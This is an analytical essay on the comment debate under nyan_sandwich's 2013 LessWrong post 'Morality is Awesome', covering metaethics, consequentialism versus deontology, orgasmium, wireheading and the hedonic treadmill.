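# The comment debate on nyan_sandwich's LessWrong post "Morality is Awesome"

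## What the post proposed

"Morality is Awesome" is a short essay that the pseudonymous nyan_sandwich posted on 6 January 2013 to LessWrong, a community blog about rationality. It proposes that where people usually ask whether something is right or good, they should ask whether it is awesome, and go with the answer. nyan_sandwich offered this as an introduction to the much longer writings on morality by Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, and told readers not to take it too seriously.

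The post takes about three minutes to read and drew 437 comments. As of April 2026, it had both the most comments and the highest score in LessWrong's listing for January 2013. Its score, a tally of readers' votes, was 146 points, down from 148 in about late 2022. The next highest was a farewell to the programmer Aaron Swartz, with 120. Votes and comments reflect readers' interest in a post, but not necessarily their agreement with it. LessWrong's *Ethics & Morality* page lists it as one of five example posts.

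Two days before the essay appeared, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013) wrote on his blog, in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, that a debate on morality had been "brewing of late" on the site. Much of that debate concerned metaethics, the study of what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes moral claims true. Zoë Johnson King describes one puzzle in *Introducing Metaethics*. Facts, such as the fact that grass is green, don't normally require anyone to do anything, so it is strange to think that some might. The LessWrong explainer *What is Metaethics?* classes such puzzles as "second order" questions. First-order questions are about which acts and outcomes are good, and people can argue about those without settling what "good" means.

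Two families of first-order theory come up throughout the comments. Consequentialism holds that acts should be judged by their outcomes, while deontology holds that they should be judged by duties and rules, and not by outcomes alone. For example, a consequentialist deciding whether to break a promise considers the consequences of breaking it, whereas a deontologist sees having made the promise as itself a reason to keep it.

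### The wizard and the whale

nyan_sandwich began with a dialogue. A wizard has turned the reader into a whale. Is this awesome? The imagined reader gives a qualified yes: a day as a whale might be fun, provided there is a way back and the mind inside stays human. But a wizard can surely do better than a whale, so the reader asks for eternal happiness.

The wizard obliges and turns the reader into orgasmium, which is matter or a mind arranged to feel the greatest possible pleasure and do nothing else. The reader finds this rather lame. A whale could at least explore the ocean. So the reader tells the wizard to maximise awesomeness, and the wizard becomes a superintelligent god who fills the universe with as much of it as the universe will hold. Whales, starships, parties and friendship may all be there, if they are awesome enough. Is this awesome? The reader agrees that it is. (nyan_sandwich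 later reopened the whale question with a number attached, in *Pinpointing Utility*.)

The orgasmium step is an argument against hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most pleasure and the least pain. By that standard, a universe of orgasmium is very hard to improve on. A reader who would still rather be the whale seems to want something besides pleasure for its own sake, perhaps exploring an ocean. Philosophers call something valued this way a terminal value. The argument is suggestive but hardly a proof, since a hedonist can answer that the reader's reluctance is a bias. One commenter on the post argued roughly this.

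The last step is odder because it is close to a tautology. Once somebody has stipulated that everything in the universe is awesome, it is difficult to deny that the universe is awesome. The same step fails with other words. A universe with as much happiness as possible, for example, sounds fine until one pictures orgasmium. nyan_sandwich intended this difference. "Happiness" names one definite thing, which a sufficiently powerful wizard could supply at the expense of everything else, whereas "awesome" leaves the contents of the universe to the judgement of whoever is asked.

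### The theory behind the joke

Yudkowsky's 2008 post *The Meaning of Right* helps explain why anyone would want such a word. In that post, which closed a long series, he tried to dissolve the question of what "should" means by asking how a certain cognitive algorithm feels from inside. When people judge an act, their brains weigh many considerations at once, most of them unconsciously. From inside, this feels like noticing a property of the act, its rightness. People then look for that property in the world, fail to find it, and conclude either that it is deeply mysterious or that morality is an illusion.

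Yudkowsky's answer was that "right" names the complicated set of things that the judgement responds to, such as people's lives, their freedom, fairness, fun and much else. He rejected the similar claim that "right" means whatever a person happens to want. If a pill made everyone want to murder, murder would still be wrong, because "wrong" as people use the word now refers to things like the victims' lives. The pill would change what people are moved by, but not what the word refers to.

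Yudkowsky returned to the question in December 2012, less than a month before nyan_sandwich's post, in *By Which It May Be Judged*. It starts with a scene from a Terry Pratchett novel in which Death tells his granddaughter Susan that people act as if there were some rightness in the universe by which to judge it, when there is none. Yudkowsky wrote the reply he thought Susan should have given. If a heap of two apples and a heap of three apples are on a table, the product of the two numbers is six, but nobody will find a six by grinding up the table, or even the whole universe. When people judge the universe, they likewise compare it with something that is not an object in it. He called this a logical referent, meaning something fixed by definition and reasoning, as the product of two and three is.

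He also argued that no one should wish for a great stone tablet with the true morality written on it. The point goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. If a tablet commanded cruelty, decent people would think the tablet was wrong, not that cruelty was right. They must therefore already be judging by something else, so they lose nothing by not having a tablet.

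One commenter summarized Yudkowsky's metaethics as the view that "morality" is just a name for what we care about, so the question of why we should care about morality has no interesting answer. Another pointed out that this summary depends heavily on the word "we". If people's moral intuitions differ widely enough, there may be no single set of things for "morality" to name. nyan_sandwich's proposal has the same problem, because two people can both say "awesome" with complete confidence and have different universes in mind.

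The other piece of background is complexity of value, the claim that human values are many and cannot be reduced to one simple thing such as happiness. nyan_sandwich linked to Yudkowsky's 2007 post *Fake Utility Functions*, which criticises people who think they have found the one great principle from which all of ethics follows, and who would happily program it into a superintelligent machine. For example, someone whose principle is complexity, when asked about a mother's love for her children, would reply that parent-child relationships are complex, so a machine that maximised complexity would encourage them.

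Yudkowsky thought this argument failed for two reasons. First, a machine that really was searching for complexity would keep looking past motherhood for something more complex. Second, someone who cared about complexity above all would defend mother-love because it adds to complexity, so a person who defends complexity because it leads to mother-love must care about the love. In his view people have "a thousand shards of desire", none of which is derived from the others. A parent loves a child without first working out that this serves some further end. He compared reducing human morality to a simple formula to compressing a large computer file down to ten bits.

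### The case for the word

nyan_sandwich advised readers to pick a better label and get on with it, rather than carefully study the thousand shards. The reasons for choosing "awesome" are mostly claims about how different words affect the people who use them, and nyan_sandwich had only personal experience to support them. A commenter fairly described the post's basis as "this works for me".

"Morality is Awesome" opens with the complaint that "right" is a philosophical landmine. Certain words trigger ready-made thoughts in whoever hears them. Trying to clear up the confusion triggers more such thoughts, in other people too, and soon everyone is discussing a well-worn topic that has little to do with the original question. The word "right", for example, will lead someone to ask whether morality can exist without God. nyan_sandwich expected "awesome" to avoid this problem because it isn't a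 philosophical term. The word has plenty of other associations, though, and a good part of the thread is about them.

For nyan_sandwich, the vagueness of "awesome" was another advantage. Yudkowsky had diagnosed the mistake of stretching a favourite principle until it seems to cover everything one already values, and nyan_sandwich put this mistake to use. Stretching is dangerous when the principle is happiness, because happiness is something definite and a person might actually maximise it. Stretching "awesome" does no harm because the word has so little content of its own. It expands to take in all of a person's moral intuitions, with no literal meaning left over to be maximised by accident.

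I find this the cleverest of the reasons and also the most exposed.

A word that covers everything a person values will also cover values that nobody thinks of as moral. A reader commenting on *Fake Utility Functions* had already objected that some preferences, such as a taste for one flavour of ice cream over another, are morally neutral. An excellent sundae and the end of a famine can both be awesome, and calling them so doesn't show that one matters more. Another reader of the same post liked to compress a personal morality into a few explicit values and then look for places where the compressed version failed, and often found that the original morality needed changing. "Awesome" can't be used this way because the test requires a principle with some definite content.

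nyan_sandwich also held that "awesome" already refers to the things "good" is supposed to refer to, so that a wizard who really did maximise awesomeness would produce a good universe. Nor does the word have another job to do. People who redefine "happiness" or "utility" to mean everything worthwhile keep sliding back to the older meanings, and nyan_sandwich thought "awesome" would spare them that.

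Whether "awesome" and "good" apply to the same things is a question of usage, and there are possible counterexamples in both directions. A daring bank robbery might strike people as awesome without being good, while hardly anyone calls working sewers awesome, though they are very good. nyan_sandwich's own example of something that is not awesome was children dying of hunger, for which "not awesome" sounds bizarrely mild. Several commenters worried about cases like this and asked whether a search for awesomeness would overlook ordinary welfare. If the two words match perfectly, swapping them doesn't change which outcomes are best, so the benefit has to come entirely from people thinking more clearly when they use "awesome".

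nyan_sandwich argued that people already know how to tell what is awesome. "Goodness" can feel like a hidden essence that takes years of study to discover, whereas "awesome" brings to mind concrete things that people can judge without a theory. This turns Yudkowsky's point about the stone tablet into practical advice that people don't need to search for a standard they already use. nyan_sandwich thought the procedure behind these judgments would be enormously complicated to write out in full, and that so far it exists only in human brains. It can also shift, since a new argument or perspective may change what a person finds awesome. That leaves some room for reflection, but perhaps not enough for the commenter who complained that people call things awesome without thinking at all.

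Finally, nyan_sandwich claimed that "'Awesome' is implicitly consequentialist." Asking "Is this right?" tends to make people think of rules and virtues, whereas "Is this awesome?" is meant to make them picture a whole possible world and ask how much they like it. The broken promise would then be one feature of that world among many, along with everyone whom breaking it would help or hurt. Consequentialists will welcome this shift, but a deontologist has reason to be suspicious of it, because the choice of word would favor one side of an old dispute before anyone had offered an argument. Commenters soon questioned whether the word has this effect, since people readily apply it to things like a white-water rafting trip.

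## Whether the word "awesome" is neutral

nyan_sandwich's claim that "awesome" carries little philosophical baggage doesn't sit easily with the claim that it nudges people towards judging outcomes. A word that nudges people towards one family of moral theories isn't neutral between them, while a word with no content of its own seems unlikely to nudge anybody anywhere.

### The rafting exchange

A commenter tested the claim about outcomes by imagining someone who hears about a white-water rafting trip and says it was awesome. The commenter wrote that this listener is probably not thinking about the trip's consequences, and has probably hardly thought at all. Since people usually say "awesome" without thinking, the commenter argued, anyone who settles moral questions by asking what is awesome will be "moralizing without thinking at all".

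The first reply was that consequentialism can apply to past events. If it was good that the trip happened, then the decision to go and the circumstances that made it possible were good too. This is a fair account of consequentialism, but the critic was explicitly talking about psychology. In a theory, "awesome" can count as a verdict on an outcome even if the listener was only being polite.

A defender then granted that people say "awesome" without thinking, but denied that this was a fault. The defender said the word was meant to bypass conscious reasoning, which they thought had a poor record in formal philosophy, and reach common-sense intuitions. The defender also raised three worries that seemed more serious: people may be bad at predicting which states of the world they will approve of, they may disagree about what is awesome, and what is right may not depend on approval at all.

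Misprediction is a problem for "good" as well. Someone who books a rafting trip because it sounds awesome, then spends it cold and frightened, would probably have made the same mistake by asking whether it sounded good.

*On Awesomeness*, a blog post from the American philosophy radio programme Philosophy Talk, notes that many people think Elon Musk is awesome for trying to colonise Mars. The writer disagrees, but might reconsider if Musk spent some of those billions on ending world hunger. The post treats this as a difference of opinion, not a misuse of the word. People can disagree about what is good in the same way, so such disagreement isn't a special defect of "awesome".

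Yudkowsky's murder pill would presumably make people call murder awesome too, and they would be wrong. nyan_sandwich could borrow Yudkowsky's answer and tie the meaning of "awesome" to people's present judgements. But that would treat "awesome" exactly like "right" and bring back the metaethics the new word was meant to let people skip.

The critic replied by explaining why thoughtless judgement seemed dangerous, without addressing any of this. Some people never consider the ethics of homosexuality because their pastor tells them it is a sin. Others never consider the ethics of invading a country because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that it was behind an attack. The critic conceded that "awesome" seemed to avoid such problems to some extent, and might do better than many current ethical systems. This is plausible for the first example, since asking whether two people's life together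 is awesome doesn't bring a pastor's teaching to mind. It is less plausible for the second, since plenty of people have found the start of a war exciting.

The defender replied that people should reason consciously about what the consequences will be and then consult their gut about whether they like them. The defender argued that a chain of reasoning must eventually end in a preference that somebody simply holds, or it is very unlikely to satisfy anyone's preferences. For the rafting trip, this would mean finding out how often rafts overturn and what the trip costs before asking whether the whole thing sounds awesome. That is sensible advice, but the word "awesome" helps only with the second step, because it doesn't prompt anyone to look up accident rates. The defender asked how to get people to do both steps, and the critic admitted to not being sure.

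### Outcomes and actions

The critic noticed an ambiguity in the post's line "'Awesome' is implicitly consequentialist." The critic had read it as a claim that people who call an action awesome are judging its consequences. The defender seemed to mean that people should look at the consequences and ask whether *those* are awesome. The critic objected that only someone who already thinks in terms of consequences would do that, and tentatively suggested that people read their existing morality into the word. On this view, a consequentialist who says "awesome" would be thinking of outcomes, and a deontologist of duties fulfilled.

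The commenter who answered was almost certainly nyan_sandwich, because they began "I meant that" and explained the line from the post. They argued that people should look at the awesomeness of outcomes, not actions, and that "awesome" prompts them to do this more effectively than "good" does. They acknowledged that a "hardcore explicit deontologist" might import old beliefs into the new word, against the spirit of the essay. But they expected people who merely lean towards deontology when they hear "good" to be substantially more consequentialist when they hear "awesome".

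This reply predicts that most people will not simply carry their old morality over, which answers the critic's hypothesis. But it also gives an instruction, and so accepts that the proposal has a morality built in. Suppose that a person can stop five others from breaking their promises by breaking one promise, all else being equal. If each broken promise makes the world a little less awesome, the person should break the promise, because the world with one broken promise is more awesome than the world with five. Many deontologists would say that the person should keep it, because each of us has a duty to keep our own promises rather than a duty to minimise the number of broken promises in the world. Someone who may ask only which outcome is more awesome cannot easily reach that answer.

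A milder reading of "implicitly consequentialist" would avoid this conflict. In a separate LessWrong post about philosophical landmines, nyan_sandwich listed "consequentialism" as one, because remarks about thinking through the results of one's actions kept turning into arguments about "Consequentialism, the Capitalized Moral Theory". If "awesome" only reminds people to consider what will happen, most deontologists have no reason to object, since they care about outcomes too.

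In another exchange, though, nyan_sandwich defended the capitalised theory, arguing that consequentialism is correct because it tends to follow from basic axioms, such as the idea that moral responsibility spreads backwards from an outcome to whatever caused it, and that deontologists who accept such axioms will become consequentialists if they reflect long enough.

A commenter objected that the post had assumed this controversial claim without arguing for it, and had inflated the word "consequentialist" until it covered every interesting party to the dispute, "whether they realize it or not". Someone linked to an existing LessWrong post, *Avoid inflationary use of terms*, in the comments on the day the essay appeared. The objector added that the case for the label "awesome" was equally good whether or not deontologists are secretly consequentialists. That seems true if the case is that the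 word avoids tedious arguments, but not if it is that the word pushes people towards consequentialism.

nyan_sandwich did make one large concession to rules. Consequentialists have to follow some procedure in practice, and a good procedure may include rules like "Don't kill anyone even if it's the right thing to do". Another commenter explained why such a rule might help. In any concrete situation people have motives that have nothing to do with morality, and these leak into their moral calculations. Someone who settled on clear rules beforehand has less room to cheat. (A further commenter, citing work by David Lyons from 1965, warned that if the rules keep acquiring exceptions, they collapse back into judging each act by its own consequences.) The argument about leaks is awkward for "awesome". A gut verdict delivered on the spot is just what those rules guard against, and a taste for excitement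 is an obvious candidate for leaking in.

### What else the word carries

As nyan_sandwich noted in the separate post on the subject, whether a word is a landmine depends on the hearer as well as the word. Some readers already had associations with "awesome". One commenter said that the fashion for awesomeness began in comics, where a backlash was well under way. If someone calls a piece by the comics writer Grant Morrison awesome, the commenter said, the medium's tastemakers will say they see what that person means, but it's a good comic too. Dismissing a work as "awesome" suggests that its author wrote it for the blurb. To these readers the word suggests spectacle and a slightly embarrassing taste for it, rather than simply meaning "good". Another commenter wondered whether "awesome" would sound as silly as "groovy" in a couple of decades.

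The meaning of "awesome" has changed before. Ammon Shea, who writes about the history of English usage, notes on Dictionary.com that "awful" and "awesome" had very similar meanings, related to inspiring dread, for much of their history. "Awful" began to change at the start of the nineteenth century. "Awesome" changed later and is now a general exclamation of approval. This supports nyan_sandwich's view that the modern word has little content of its own, but its meaning could change again.

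The philosopher Nick Riggle (2016), in *How being awesome became the great imperative of our time*, argued that the word "awesome" has more content than people suppose. His main example is Jeremy Fry, who was at a Boston Celtics basketball game in 2009 when the stadium camera turned to him. Fry jumped up and danced through the crowd, miming to a Bon Jovi song, and much of his section soon joined in. One man pushed him away. YouTube commenters repeatedly call Fry awesome and say that the man who pushed him sucks.

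Riggle explains both verdicts with the idea of a social opening. Most of the time people act out roles, such as customer or cashier, much as anyone else would. A social opening is a chance to step outside the role and recognise each other as individuals. For example, a customer paying for coffee might remark that it is a small price to become human again. A barista who answers "Welcome back" takes up the opening, while one who says "Um" and hands over the coffee refuses it. Riggle says that people suck when they refuse an opening they could have taken up, and that awesome people are those who are good at creating openings.

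This is why he thinks "awesome" means something different from "excellent". The rock band Grizzly Bear are excellent because they perform their intricate songs almost perfectly. The folk singer Pete Seeger was awesome because he sometimes barely sang his own songs and instead got a room full of strangers to sing them together. The Blog of the APA's *from awe to awesome* (2017) adds that meals and sports teams can also be excellent without being awesome.

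If Riggle is right, the word favours people who are sociable and willing to break small norms. It also describes character before outcomes. The subtitle of his essay calls awesomeness "the great virtue of our age", whereas nyan_sandwich wanted a word that would stop people from thinking about virtues. Riggle's account also suggests another explanation for the thoughtless listener in the rafting story. Someone who tells a friend about an adventure is offering an opening, and "awesome!" is an easy way to take it up. The listener may not be evaluating the trip at all, whether by its consequences or by anything else.

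Riggle's evidence is mostly his own sense of a few well-chosen cases. He accepts that people also use "awesome" to mean excellent, and he reports the complaint that the word is now so broad that it means almost nothing. He is also writing mainly about people and performances, while nyan_sandwich applied the word to whole universes. Someone who calls a universe awesome needn't have an event like a sing-along in mind. Riggle's essay is evidence that the word has other associations, but it is weaker evidence that they distort anyone's moral judgement.

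### A survey to settle it

nyan_sandwich suggested an experiment. The next LessWrong survey, a questionnaire for users of the site, could include some scenarios for people to rank by awesomeness, others to rank by goodness and others by rightness. The answers would show how intuitions vary with the wording, and with whether people claim to be deontologists or consequentialists. nyan_sandwich, who therefore seems to have been the commenter behind the "this works for me" remark, hoped that the results would put the post's claims on a more solid footing.

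The critic doubted that LessWrong users were the right people to ask, because they are more consequentialist and more alike than most people, so a difference between the two camps would be hard to see. nyan_sandwich replied that if there were too few deontologists, this would show up in the statistics, and that the essay was "hardly aimed at people-in-general". The critic accepted the second point but still thought it would be interesting to try the test elsewhere, and the exchange produced no data.

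The survey could miss a real effect of wording if too few deontologists answer. Suppose that each person rates the same scenarios under one randomly chosen wording, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings spread) between two wordings, using the conventional 5% threshold for significance. They would need roughly 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.5², or about 63, people for each wording, and a small correction brings this to 64. If only 60 deontologists answered, three wordings would leave 20 people for each, and the researchers could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. That would be a very large effect for a change of one word. If they found no difference, the result would hardly count against nyan_sandwich, because they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

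The proposed design has another flaw, which more respondents would not fix. If people rank some scenarios by awesomeness and others by goodness, any difference in their answers might come from the scenarios rather than the wording. Assigning the wordings to scenarios at random would solve this. Duty and the best outcome would also have to conflict in each scenario, as in the case of the six promises, since otherwise the same choice is right under both theories.

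Who counts as a deontologist also matters. nyan_sandwich had already allowed that committed deontologists might read duties into "awesome", so finding that they do would not refute the prediction, which was about people who lean towards deontology without having adopted it as a theory. Asking people which theory they hold would miss many of these people. The critic's better idea was to sort people by how they responded to "good" and then compare each group's answers for "good" and "awesome".

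That method could also mislead, because anyone's answers vary a little from one occasion to the next. A group picked for giving unusually duty-minded answers will tend to give less duty-minded ones when tested again, even if the wording stays the same. "Awesome" would then seem to have made them more consequentialist when it had no effect. To avoid this, the researchers could sort people using one set of "good" scenarios, then give everyone a new set and ask half of each group about "good" again and the other half about "awesome".

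## Whether awesomeness neglects welfare

Even a perfect survey would only show whether the word "awesome" changes people's moral judgements, not whether it improves them. The word might make them worse by drawing attention away from food, warmth and freedom from pain and towards parties and starships. One commenter, who had nearly the opposite worry, was persuaded by the post that awesomeness has to be part of morality and that too much of morality may aim only at safety and comfort. But they also saw a smaller group for whom only awesomeness matters, and they wanted a balance between the ordinary and the extraordinary.

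### The mechanical squid

The commenter who replied used to put making the world weird and interesting first. For twelve years they had wished for a gigantic mechanical squid to wander by. Halfway through Burning Man, a week-long festival in the Nevada desert, one did, spouting fire from its tentacles, but the commenter didn't care. Two days of uniform weirdness had been enough for them to get used to such things, and they were "really pissed off" about it.

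This is the hedonic treadmill, the tendency to get used to good things until they stop adding to enjoyment. The festival-goer concluded that an ideal world is mostly ordinary, in whatever way is easiest to maintain, with moments of awesomeness that people can notice, appreciate and reminisce about later. In this view, endless parties in space whales would be little better than a heaven full of gold where nobody has to work. Another commenter disagreed, and thought that getting completely used to the bizarre was one of the best parts of an awesome life, since a really awesome person can easily break into a military base twice.

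The squid story shows that novelty wears off, but that isn't enough to make the case for a mostly ordinary world. Suppose a person enjoys a day by the difference between what it offers and what they are used to, and half of that gap closes overnight. An ordinary day offers 0 and a squid offers 10. If squids come every day, enjoyment runs 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, for a total of 20. If a squid comes only once, enjoyment is 10 on the first day, then −5, −2.5, −1.25 and so on, because ordinary life is now a let-down. The total is zero, so an occasional squid is no better than none.

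The festival-goer therefore has to assume that returning to normal life doesn't hurt much. If ordinary days count as zero, a weekly squid adds about 9.9 every week indefinitely, while the total from daily squids still levels off at 20. Fond memories might make the return easier, in which case the remark about reminiscing would support the argument.

A sceptic applied the festival-goer's reasoning to heating. People where the sceptic lives used to be cold in winter, and now the sceptic can lounge around in underwear during a snowstorm. Someone who reasoned like the festival-goer back then would have concluded that houses should stay cold for most of the winter, with a fire for parties so that the guests appreciate the warmth.

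The festival-goer answered "Yes and no." They liked to walk in the cold for half an hour to two hours before coming in for hot chocolate, and they left the heating off until the cold interfered with their work. They thought it was probably valuable for at least one part of life to be very low quality by modern Western standards most of the time.

The sceptic sympathised but doubted that choosing to be cold when it is pleasant is the same as having no choice. The sceptic also noted that people a hundred years ago would have found it just as sensible to recommend hardship by the standards of their day, and people a hundred years from now probably will too. The sceptic suspected that if the advice sounds right from any starting point, people benefit from variety rather than ordinariness. The doubt about choice matters more for welfare. A cold walk that ends in hot chocolate requires a warm house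 to come back to, so the festival-goer enjoys hardship partly because their basic needs are already met.

Another commenter suggested that people adapt to some things less than others, and guessed that they adapt more slowly to having simple, evolutionarily old needs met, such as food, sleep, moderate temperatures and health. These are roughly the bottom of Abraham Maslow's pyramid, which ranks human needs from bodily ones up to self-fulfilment. On this view, people should keep their food and warmth steady and vary the things they adapt to faster. A reply observed that "acceptance of facts" is near the top of the pyramid, so a happy life would apparently include a highly variable supply of it.

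Different rates of adaptation would make a large difference, though the joke about the pyramid is fair. In the simple model above, a person who closes only 1% of the gap each day still gets about 37% of the original enjoyment from a warm house after 100 days, while enjoyment of the daily squid falls to 0.1% after ten days. The commenter had only intuition to support the guess, but most people who have been hungry would probably share that intuition.

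The commenter who made the joke also asked how a conversation about ideal worlds and awesomeness had turned into one about happiness. nyan_sandwich had hoped that the word "awesome" would keep people from returning to older standards, but in this thread they did so within a few comments.

The squid story is a weaker objection to the proposal than it looks. nyan_sandwich applied "awesome" to whole outcomes, and a world full of squids and bored people isn't an especially awesome outcome. The story is a stronger objection to the idea that people can recognise awesome outcomes by gut feeling, since the festival-goer had twelve years to imagine the squid and still misjudged it. People also mispredict what will be good, but "awesome" probably makes the problem worse, because it brings to mind the kind of thing whose appeal fades fastest.

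One commenter thought the treadmill was no problem for awesomeness. The commenter imagined a magic pill that makes the thirtieth cake in a huge pile as tasty as the first cake after three days of fasting, and said that a person thinking about awesomeness will call the pill boring and throw it away.

This is persuasive about cake. But the thirtieth child saved from hunger matters as much as the first, and hearing about the thirtieth rescue is much less exciting, so people who let their excitement guide them will undervalue it. nyan_sandwich could correctly answer that a world in which the thirtieth child starves is plainly less awesome, but seeing that requires counting the children rather than going by how awesome each rescue feels.

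The festival-goer seems to have reached a similar view in practice. When asked about their new priorities, they named humanist culture and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited time and money. They still occasionally played hide-and-seek in a dark apartment building, and thought they probably weren't doing nearly enough exciting things.

Another commenter weighed spectacle against harm more directly, writing that we want to keep clever supervillains but "maximize their cleverness-to-evil ratio." Getting rid of them would still be better than letting them do evil, the commenter added. The usual method is to make them fictional, but the commenter thought we could do better. A reply called for more pranksters.

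The remark is a joke, but it contains a sensible idea. People can enjoy what they like about a daring bank robbery without the harm, through a novel or a prank. As a formula, though, the ratio would rank people badly. A villain with a cleverness of 10 and an evil of 1 scores 10, whereas a dull nuisance with a cleverness of 1 and an evil of 0.01 scores 100. The ratio also stays the same if a thousand equally wicked villains replace one. Subtracting the harm from the fun, with a heavy weight on the harm, would be better. Either way, somebody has to track the harm separately, and asking "is this awesome?" doesn't remind anyone to do so.

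### Refusing orgasmium

One commenter objected to the orgasmium step in the post's opening dialogue and asked whether the forum was now "collectively anti-orgasmium". They wrote that being orgasmium is by definition more pleasant than not being it, so refusing to become it is "a hedonistic utilitarian mistake, full stop." They immediately took some of this back, because a human being can make other people happier and orgasmium presumably can't. In a footnote, they asked, "We're all hedonistic utilitarians, right?"

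One commenter replied "… no?" on the day the post appeared and linked to Yudkowsky's essay *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. The comment received 27 points. Another commenter explained that most people on the site were "preferentists or similar", meaning roughly that they judge outcomes by how well people's preferences are satisfied. The same commenter added that some weren't consequentialists at all.

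Yudkowsky's essay defends valuing things other than mental states. For example, a person might reasonably prefer making a few real scientific discoveries to merely feeling that they had made many. The hedonist admitted that this didn't sound ridiculous, but compared it to the reasoning of a dying patient who refuses antibiotics because she wants to keep her body natural. The hedonist said that her choice and Yudkowsky's are both misguided, though not wrong, since choices can't be wrong.

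Several people answered that the patient is probably confused about facts. If she knew more chemistry and medicine, she would see that "natural" doesn't mark the difference she thinks it does, and would want the antibiotics. The hedonist hadn't identified any similar confusion in someone who wants to make real discoveries.

The fullest reply described two mistakes people can make about wanting. They can think they want something and find on reflection that they don't, or they can want it because of a false belief about it. But someone who has the relevant facts right, knows their own mind and still doesn't want to become orgasmium is not mistaken. The hedonist can show that refusing means less pleasure, but that doesn't show a mistake by somebody who also wants other things. The hedonist protested that they had only called it a *hedonistic utilitarian* mistake, which was "mathematically true".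 That is true if one ignores effects on other people, but it means only that the refuser has broken a rule they never accepted.

This answer also creates a problem for nyan_sandwich. If nobody can be mistaken about what they ultimately want, then a reader who sincerely finds orgasmium awesome isn't mistaken either, and the opening dialogue works only on readers who already agree with its conclusion.

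It is also doubtful that anyone who refuses has the relevant facts, since nobody has ever been orgasmium. One commenter said that the refuser and the hedonist were each relying on a different "cached heuristic", a stored rule of thumb that might not hold in so strange a case. Asking "is this awesome?" invites this kind of stored answer. *Why No Wireheading*, a LessWrong post from June 2011, had already asked whether the many users who didn't want wireheading were wrong. Wireheading means producing the feeling of reward directly, without the events that normally cause it. A commenter there said no, but asked, more usefully, whether people would change their minds once they had fully absorbed the relevant neuroscience, psychology and moral thought.

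Two more replies set aside the question of mistakes. One commenter said that becoming orgasmium would end their existence, since the orgasmium wouldn't be them in any meaningful sense, and that they didn't want to give up their life for its pleasure. Another argued on the hedonist's own terms that once everyone is orgasmium, nobody will be left to do science and find a better kind of orgasmium or a better argument against hedonism. This is a good reason for a hedonist to wait, but not to refuse forever.

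### Fyfe's kidnapped parent

A commenter offered "hard evidence" that people value more than happiness, including a review of the neuroscience by the LessWrong user lukeprog. As the commenter summarised it, the brain's signals for wanting and enjoying something mingle on the same neurons, which makes pleasure seem to be the only good. In another LessWrong discussion, someone described experiments that separated the two in rats. When researchers knocked out the "liking" system, the rats ate as much as before but stopped licking their lips with satisfaction. When they knocked out "wanting", the rats seemed to enjoy food but weren't especially motivated to seek it. Results like these count against the theory that people only ever want pleasure, but a hedonist can accept them and still say that only pleasure makes an outcome good.

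The other part was a thought experiment by the writer Alonzo Fyfe. A mad scientist kidnaps a parent and child and offers the parent a choice. In the first option, the scientist tortures the child but sends the parent convincing reports that the child is happy and healthy. In the second, the child gets a happy life, with medical insurance, an education and a good job, but the parent hears fake screams and believes the child is being tortured. Either way, the scientist will erase the parent's memory of the choice.

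Fyfe reasons that a parent who wanted only their own happiness would take the first option, but he says the vast majority of parents report that they would take the second. In his view, people choose to make true the things they desire to be true, such as their child being healthy and happy. Fyfe gives no data in the passage for his claim about the majority, and neither does the commenter who quoted it. The claim is easy to believe, though, and one reader liked the example enough to ask whether it was too long for the site's rationality quotes thread.

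Fyfe's example is weaker against the hedonist in this thread than its reception suggests. Hedonistic utilitarianism counts everybody's pleasure and pain, including the child's. A lifetime of torture for the child is presumably worse than a lifetime of grief for the parent, so a hedonistic utilitarian would choose the parent's grief too. Fyfe is arguing against the view that each person seeks only their own happiness. Even a defender of that view could reply that the memory loss comes after the choice, and that the thought of condemning one's child may be unbearable while one is choosing.

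To test hedonistic utilitarianism, the example would have to keep everyone's experiences the same and change only the facts. Suppose a mathematician can either prove a theorem or falsely believe for life that they have proved it. Both lives feel identical, and nobody else will ever know or care. Many people would prefer the real proof, but I doubt this preference is nearly as strong or widespread as a parent's wish to spare a child from suffering. Much of the force of Fyfe's story comes from the child's suffering, which the hedonist already counts.

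### The awesomeness pill

If orgasmium is too dull to be awesome, a pill might still supply awesomeness itself. One commenter rejected this idea: "Awesomeness is more complex than can be achieved with wireheading." Another couldn't believe that an awesomeness pill was the one problem too complex for a superintelligent agent to solve. The reply was that somebody could certainly make a pill that convinced people they were living awesome lives, complete with "rocket-powered tyrannosaurs" and black leather lab coats, but that hallucinating those things, or just feeling awesome, isn't enough.

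That answer replaces the first objection with a better one. Complexity of value implies that a pill that delivers only pleasure will leave out most of what people care about. It doesn't rule out a complicated pill that delivers convincing experiences of friendship, discovery and adventure in the right proportions. To reject that pill, one has to hold that some values concern what actually happens, not just what it is like to experience it. A person could believe either claim without the other.

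The pill's main defender saw this and asked, "Can't I simulate everything I care about?" They imagined spending eternity in Valhalla, the hall of dead warriors in Norse myth, polishing their skills and having fun, and asked what was wrong with a pill that could provide the same or better. If their space fleet flew past a billboard announcing that it was all an illusion, they would smirk and perhaps blow up the billboard with rainbow lasers. They would also feel sorry for people with real fleets, because those fleets would be a bit less awesome and use much more energy.

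The defender did have trouble imagining how the pill would work for achievement. They could easily picture intense pleasure on its own, but intense achievement felt wrong without at least the belief that one was flying a spaceship. This supports complexity, since it suggests that a good pill would have to simulate events as well as intensify feelings, but it doesn't show that the spaceship would have to be real.

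One commenter's roommate once took hallucinogenic mushrooms and spent about two hours knocking over a jug of orange juice and picking it up again. The roommate said, apparently sincerely, that it was the best thing ever, but it looked pretty silly from the outside. Both are gut reactions to the same experience, and nyan_sandwich's test doesn't specify whose to use. The pill raises a similar problem, because people would favour reality if asked before taking it but the pill if asked afterwards.

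The defender of the pill had a reasonable answer to the question of when to ask, which was to judge possible futures by their present values. They would refuse a change that made them enjoy eating babies, however satisfying, because they object to eating babies now. They disliked large changes to their memories for similar reasons, but they minded deception least and concluded that they didn't "value truth that much". This position is consistent, but by the same standard, someone who does value truth has good reason to refuse the pill, and neither person can refute the other by calling their own choice "awesome".

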